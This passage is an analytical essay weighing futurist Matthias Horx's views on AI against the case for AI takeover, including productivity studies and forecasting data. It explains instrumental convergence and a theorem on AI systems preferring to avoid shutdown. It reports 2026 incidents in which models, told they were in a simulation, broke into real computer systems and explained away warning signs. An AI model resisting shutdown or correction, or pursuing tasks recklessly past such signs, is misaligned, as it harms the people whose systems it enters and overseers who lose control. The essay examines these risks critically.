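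Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Yang studied how AI affects coding, software releases and downloads. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), they found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. At the upper figure, each unit of coding activity led to fewer than half as many releases as before.

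The two studies are more compatible than they seem, because they measured output at different stages. He and colleagues counted an intermediate product at a single firm, where output doubled on command. Demirer, Musolff and Yang also counted releases, and by that stage most of the gain had disappeared. Some of it probably went into reviewing, testing and deciding what to release, and some of the extra code may have been of little use. Horx's scepticism about promised savings therefore looks sensible. His stronger claim, that the effort of correction usually outweighs the savings, does not, because releases still rose by 30% and his claim implies they should not have risen at all.

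Horx's claim is about the hours people spend correcting AI, which neither set of figures measures. Programming is also not representative of all office work. A developer can run a program to see whether it works, but an editor has no such test for a market report that is correct but dull, and may be quicker starting again. Horx also compares AI with a practised team as if a company had to choose between them. Most teams that use AI in 2026 are practised teams, so the useful comparison is between the same people with and without it.

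### Quiet machines

Horx is much more favorable to AI that works in the background. On the podcast he divided AI into two strands. One is generative AI, the "stochastic parrot" that could write love letters to two thousand people in three seconds. The other is used in laboratories to search for new molecules and in power grids to coordinate electricity from two or three million small producers. He called the effect of this second strand the silent impact and thought it was enormous. He still preferred this kind of AI when he spoke to Pfister in 2025.

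This is a reasonable description of where AI does good, but the two strands are no longer separate. MAI-DxO, for example, is built on language models, so a society that wants the second strand will find it hard to do without the first.

Horx also hopes that AI will lead people back to their humanity, but he worries that the opposite could happen. In what he calls the matrix effect, people build machines to serve them and then change themselves and their surroundings to suit the machines. He argued, for example, that cars can drive themselves safely at speed on a motorway only if they can interpret the whole road, which rules out roadworks with crooked lane markings. Schools could similarly be reshaped to suit machines if digital education came to mean automated tests.

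Horx expects scarcity to help reverse this, because personal presence and real emotion will become more precious as machines produce more of everything else. In the meantime, he expects creative workers, including himself, to have "big problems". He also expects resistance if companies put AI on top of everything, because he thinks most people do not want to lose the human element. "That will regulate itself", he added, applying his rule of trend and counter-trend again. His evidence in 2025 came from other media. Ireland was introducing a minimum age for smartphones, and he said that the number of people using social media was already falling. Both are signs that people can turn against a technology, but a government has to pass and enforce a minimum age, so it is an odd example of self-regulation.

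Horx is most convincing when his argument does not depend on what machines can do. Children like the idea of a computer that does their homework and takes out the rubbish, he said on the podcast, until a clever girl asks whether she will still be allowed to paint and talk if the computer does all the painting and talking. When TÜV Nord asked him about household robots in 2017, he had already said that he would not want a robot chef, because he enjoys cooking as a social, slow, even meditative activity.

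## Do Horx's arguments answer the case for AI takeover?

Horx's arguments leave most of the case for AI takeover unanswered. He explains why people fear a takeover, but this doesn't settle whether one could happen. His claims about human intelligence are relevant to only one part of the case.

### Fear and storytelling

In 2016 Horx told Vivien Schramm of the magazine Kompass that fears about the future have little to do with reality. He thinks they come from misinformation and from people projecting their own despair onto the world. He also blamed the competition for attention, in which panic and exaggeration get most people to tune in, while nobody wants to hear that a hundred new schools have opened in Africa. Schramm added that people like to worry about dangers that are unlikely to reach them. She gave the example of smokers who worry about terrorist attacks but take the lung cancer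 they may get from smoking less seriously.

Horx was talking about the future in general, but in his 2017 essay for Monocle he counted AI takeover among the thrilling stories that make futurists famous. Orwell and Huxley are still celebrities, he wrote, "because fear needs a narrative". He kept this point in the 2022 German version.

This is probably partly true. Hostile machines make better films than machines that misunderstand instructions, and Budrich and Esser (2023) observed in *ChatGPT auf dem Weg zur Weltherrschaft?* that the public had begun to ascribe human traits to computing power, mostly bad ones and above all a hunger for power.

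But the origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. A man who fears flying because of a childhood experience may still be sitting in a plane with a faulty engine, and finding out requires inspecting the engine. Motives don't settle the question either. Müller's portrait in Jungle World attributed Horx's optimism to his customers' dislike of bad news. If that doesn't refute the optimism, the market for thrilling stories doesn't refute the warnings.

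Horx's explanation still supports a more modest conclusion. If people would believe in an AI takeover whether or not it was likely, then the belief's popularity is no evidence for it, and vivid scenarios deserve extra suspicion. Warnings from famous people deserve some suspicion too. In Profil's *Sind wir den Maschinen ausgeliefert* (2025), Sarah Spiekermann pointed out that we tend to credit computer scientists who work close to language models with extraordinary competence. One of her examples was Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who has warned of AI slipping out of control. The case for takeover therefore has to be judged on its arguments, without relying on Hinton's reputation or the films.

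When Horx talked to Schramm about overpopulation, he did more than explain the fear psychologically. He also answered it with claims that anyone can check: birth rates were falling worldwide, the population would peak at ten billion or fewer and shrink from the 2060s, and existing technology could already feed that many people. He has apparently offered nothing comparable about AI takeover.

### The case he has to answer

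Nick Bostrom set out the classic version of the case for AI takeover in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. This is close to Horx's own "ability to operate logically".

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. Skill at achieving goals doesn't determine which goals to pursue, so a very capable system could in principle care only about making paper clips. If the thesis is right, we can't assume that a sufficiently clever machine would work out for itself that it ought to be kind. But the thesis is only about what is possible, so it isn't a reason to expect a machine to have a bad goal.

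The next step is *instrumental convergence*, the claim that some means are useful for almost any end. A system can't achieve its goal if someone switches it off, and it probably won't if someone gives it a different goal. Money, computing power and influence help with nearly everything. Karl von Wendt, who took a doctorate on AI in 1988 and writes novels about its risks, discusses loss of control with Heil in the interview *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?* (2024). He concludes that once a system plans with a model of the world that includes itself, a conflict of interest with the people who want to correct it is almost inevitable.

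Alexander Turner and colleagues gave this idea a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a much simplified version, a system can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If its goal is a random ranking of the four outcomes, shutdown comes first only one time in four, so three goals in four favour staying on. With 99 other outcomes, 99 goals in a hundred would. The theorem concerns perfectly rational agents with randomly drawn goals, and developers don't choose goals that way. It shows why the pressure to stay on exists, but not how strongly it affects any real system, or whether it does at all.

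Training is therefore the central issue. Developers can't simply write a goal into a modern AI system. They reward the behaviour they want and hope that the system learns the aim behind it. Lauro Langosco and colleagues tested this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with a video game in which a character has to reach a coin. During training, the coin always lay at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the character still jumped over the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end. It had learned the wrong goal, and its training scores would not have revealed this.

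Von Wendt compares the problem to having a house built. The client has to explain what she wants, the builder may prefer to do less work for the money, and some defects show up only years later. He thinks all this is worse with AI, because we understand it less well than we do builders and can't sue it for damages.

An AI system might be capable enough to get round every attempt to correct it, its goal might differ from the one its developers intended, and controlling people might help it reach that goal. If all three were true, people could permanently lose power.

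### What would Horx's claims block?

None of these steps requires consciousness or emotion. A chess program defends its queen without feeling anything. "Goal" here means only the outcome towards which a system steers. The character in Langosco's game had a goal in this sense, reaching the right-hand edge of the screen, although presumably nobody thinks it felt any desire to get there.

Horx may be right that feelings, instinct and soul exist only in carbon-based bodies, but the argument for AI takeover would still hold. His claim would even add a reason to worry, because pity, shame and fear of reprisal sometimes restrain powerful people. A capable machine without feelings would lack these restraints unless its developers managed to build in a substitute.

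His other claim, that people remain indispensable in complex matters, does bear on the case, because if true it would rule out the assumption that a system could become capable enough to take power. Taking power is complex and would probably involve reading people, winning allies and recovering from surprises. If only creatures with bodies and instincts can do these things well, a machine with a terrible goal could fail to achieve it.

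Von Wendt replies that AI doesn't have to think as we do, just as an aeroplane doesn't have to flap its wings. It might never learn to fry an egg and still be good enough at manipulating people to get its way, as a dictator does. Or it might spread through computer networks, where intuition about people matters less. The proofs and diagnoses of 2026 also make it hard to believe that "complexity" is a general barrier. The poor judgement that Epoch AI found in open-ended research tasks is better evidence for Horx, and it may well be one reason nothing like a takeover has happened. But his argument depends on this weakness lasting, and he has given no good reason why it should.

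### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four such cases involving its Claude models. Its staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems.

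In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) judged its models' behaviour misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

This is some evidence for the claim about training. Anthropic wanted its models to stop when they might be harming a real company, but these models explained the warning signs away. The incidents also make it harder to argue that such systems can't act effectively outside a laboratory. But they weren't small takeovers, because the models were doing what people had asked them to do, in the wrong place, where a human mistake had put them. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that they sought power for some purpose of their own or resisted being switched off, which is what instrumental convergence would predict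 of a dangerous system. A sceptic can fairly call this a security failure, while someone more worried will answer that the danger Bostrom describes begins with recklessness in pursuit of a task.

### The sceptics' reply

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed the academic literature on AI as a threat to human existence. They selected 81 peer-reviewed papers that dealt mainly with the subject from 233 search results in two databases of scholarly journals. They found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points. A considerable share of the papers tied loss of control to machines becoming conscious, sentient or self-aware. One predicted that AI would develop motives once it grew aware of its "own mortality".

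That example suits Horx's argument, and such papers deserve the criticism. But the criticism doesn't apply to Bostrom's version of the takeover argument, which doesn't require an AI to awaken. The review also acknowledges that it covers only part of the debate, since much of it takes place in books and blogs. Its search dates from September 2024, well before the incidents described above.

Bareis and colleagues also argue that nobody can prove or disprove these futures, only judge how plausible they are. This resembles Horx's complaint about the runaway narrative, and it is true of the story as a whole. But researchers can test some of its steps. Langosco and colleagues tested whether a system had learned the intended goal, and researchers can also test whether a system resists shutdown.

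Other sceptics object that debating a hypothetical takeover diverts attention, money and regulation from harms that exist already, such as the market power of a few technology companies, society's dependence on their infrastructure, or the use of AI to police vulnerable groups. The German commentator Sascha Lobo has gone further and argued that distant dangers suit AI companies because they distract from present ones. Reinhard Heil, who co-wrote the review, put this to von Wendt in their interview. Von Wendt admitted that he could understand the distrust of Elon Musk and Sam Altman, but he wanted to discuss the arguments rather than the motives.

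The worry about displacement is reasonable where budgets are fixed, but weaker for rules that address both kinds of risk. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most powerful general models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties are useful whether the danger is a biased system or an uncontrollable one. Mannino, Althaus and colleagues (2015), in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, argued that the risks of superintelligence deserve very serious attention even if their probability is low.

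### What do the superforecasters expect?

Horx trusts the "superforecasters" identified by the American psychologist Philip Tetlock, who scores people's predictions and finds those who do unusually well. In Monocle, Horx called Tetlock's work one of the most exciting experiments in the future of futurism. He admired superforecasters for being self-critical, avoiding linear models and being careful about what they predict. According to the World Economic Forum's (2024) summary of the book Tetlock wrote with Dan Gardner, amateur forecasters were often more accurate than experts.

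In a 2022 forecasting tournament, Tetlock and his colleagues asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts about threats to humanity and had them debate their answers for months. Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues published the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The table gives the median estimates for AI, along with one short-term forecast.

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
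|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The top row supports Horx most strongly. The forecasters he praised thought extinction through AI very unlikely, and about one-eighth as likely as the experts did. But their estimate of 0.38%, applied to eight billion people, still corresponds to about 30 million expected deaths, which is roughly what Mannino and colleagues had in mind. The forecasters were asked about extinction, and an AI could take power without killing everyone, so the chance of a takeover should be somewhat higher.

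The superforecasters look less accurate in the bottom row, because AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, reviewed the early results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) and found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all subjects. But on four measures of AI progress, including the olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts. Both groups expected slower progress than there was, and the superforecasters, who avoid linear models, were further off.

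Their estimate of extinction is not necessarily wrong by a similar margin. The institute found no relation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and the long-term risk they expected. Someone can underestimate how fast AI learns mathematics and still be right that people will keep it under control. But nobody has a track record of forecasting as far ahead as 2100. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' predictions were little better than chance at a range of about five years.

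A later study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), explains some of the gap. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together people worried about AI and sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters. After weeks of discussion, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. Horx shares this assumption. He said on the German government's podcast in 2023 that the really great transformations in human history were always gradual, and that the industrial revolution had taken hundreds of years of practice. The assumption is a sensible starting point, but it also misled forecasters about the olympiad.

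By 2026, superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than experts, at least on one broad question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens within the century. The median superforecaster said 2047 and the median expert 2050. The panel answered in April and May, before the mathematical results of November. Horx would welcome these dates, which are far later than many in the AI industry expect. But if they are right, machines will outperform nearly all professionals within about two decades, including in the complex and emotional work where he told Pfister that people will remain indispensable.

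### The dangers Horx accepts

Horx isn't complacent about technology in general. He told the Augsburger Allgemeine in December 2024 that societies must learn to handle "toxic" media or poison themselves, and he welcomed the first serious efforts to contain the internet's harms with "at last!" On the government podcast, he listed the internet's cultural harms as hatred, intrusive ways of communicating and a constantly rising threshold of excitement. He said society had never got these under control and politicians needed to start questioning themselves earlier.

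That lesson is sound, and it fits AI takeover better than he seems to have noticed. In all his examples, a society can make mistakes, suffer and learn. Europe survived the religious wars that printing helped to inflame, and a country that gives children smartphones too early can take them away again. If an AI system gained decisive power, people might not get another chance to learn. Age limits also restrict users, whereas the danger in Bostrom's argument comes from what developers build.

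Horx's worry about the matrix effect, in which people adapt to their machines, comes closer to the debate about takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, takes a related idea much further. It argues that people could lose control without any machine seizing it, if companies and states come to need human work and judgement so little that they can ignore what people want. Horx expects resistance long before that. He said on the podcast that society would not endure "total digitalisation", and called for technology to start from human autonomy.

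He has been much less specific about policy. In 2023 he wondered whether the state might regulate or intervene to some extent where AI threatens creative jobs, and said he wouldn't want to be the minister who had to decide. He also said that technologies are hard to get rid of once they are on the market, and that this is good. He didn't mention the AI Act, which the EU was negotiating at the time.

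Von Wendt proposes halting the development of more powerful general AI until researchers know how to control it, and putting the money into specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and makes no long-term plans. Such systems are very close to the quiet, useful AI that Horx prefers. But Horx prefers it because it does good without fuss, and he hasn't argued that more powerful general AI might be too dangerous to build.

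Horx also does not appear to have taken a public position on alignment research, the AI Act or the calls in 2026 to slow AI development. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed one of these calls, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In the autumn, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside testing and government power to block risky training. Horx might favour such measures, since he has said that political action should come earlier, but he might distrust a plan from an AI company because he is suspicious of commercially driven AI stories.
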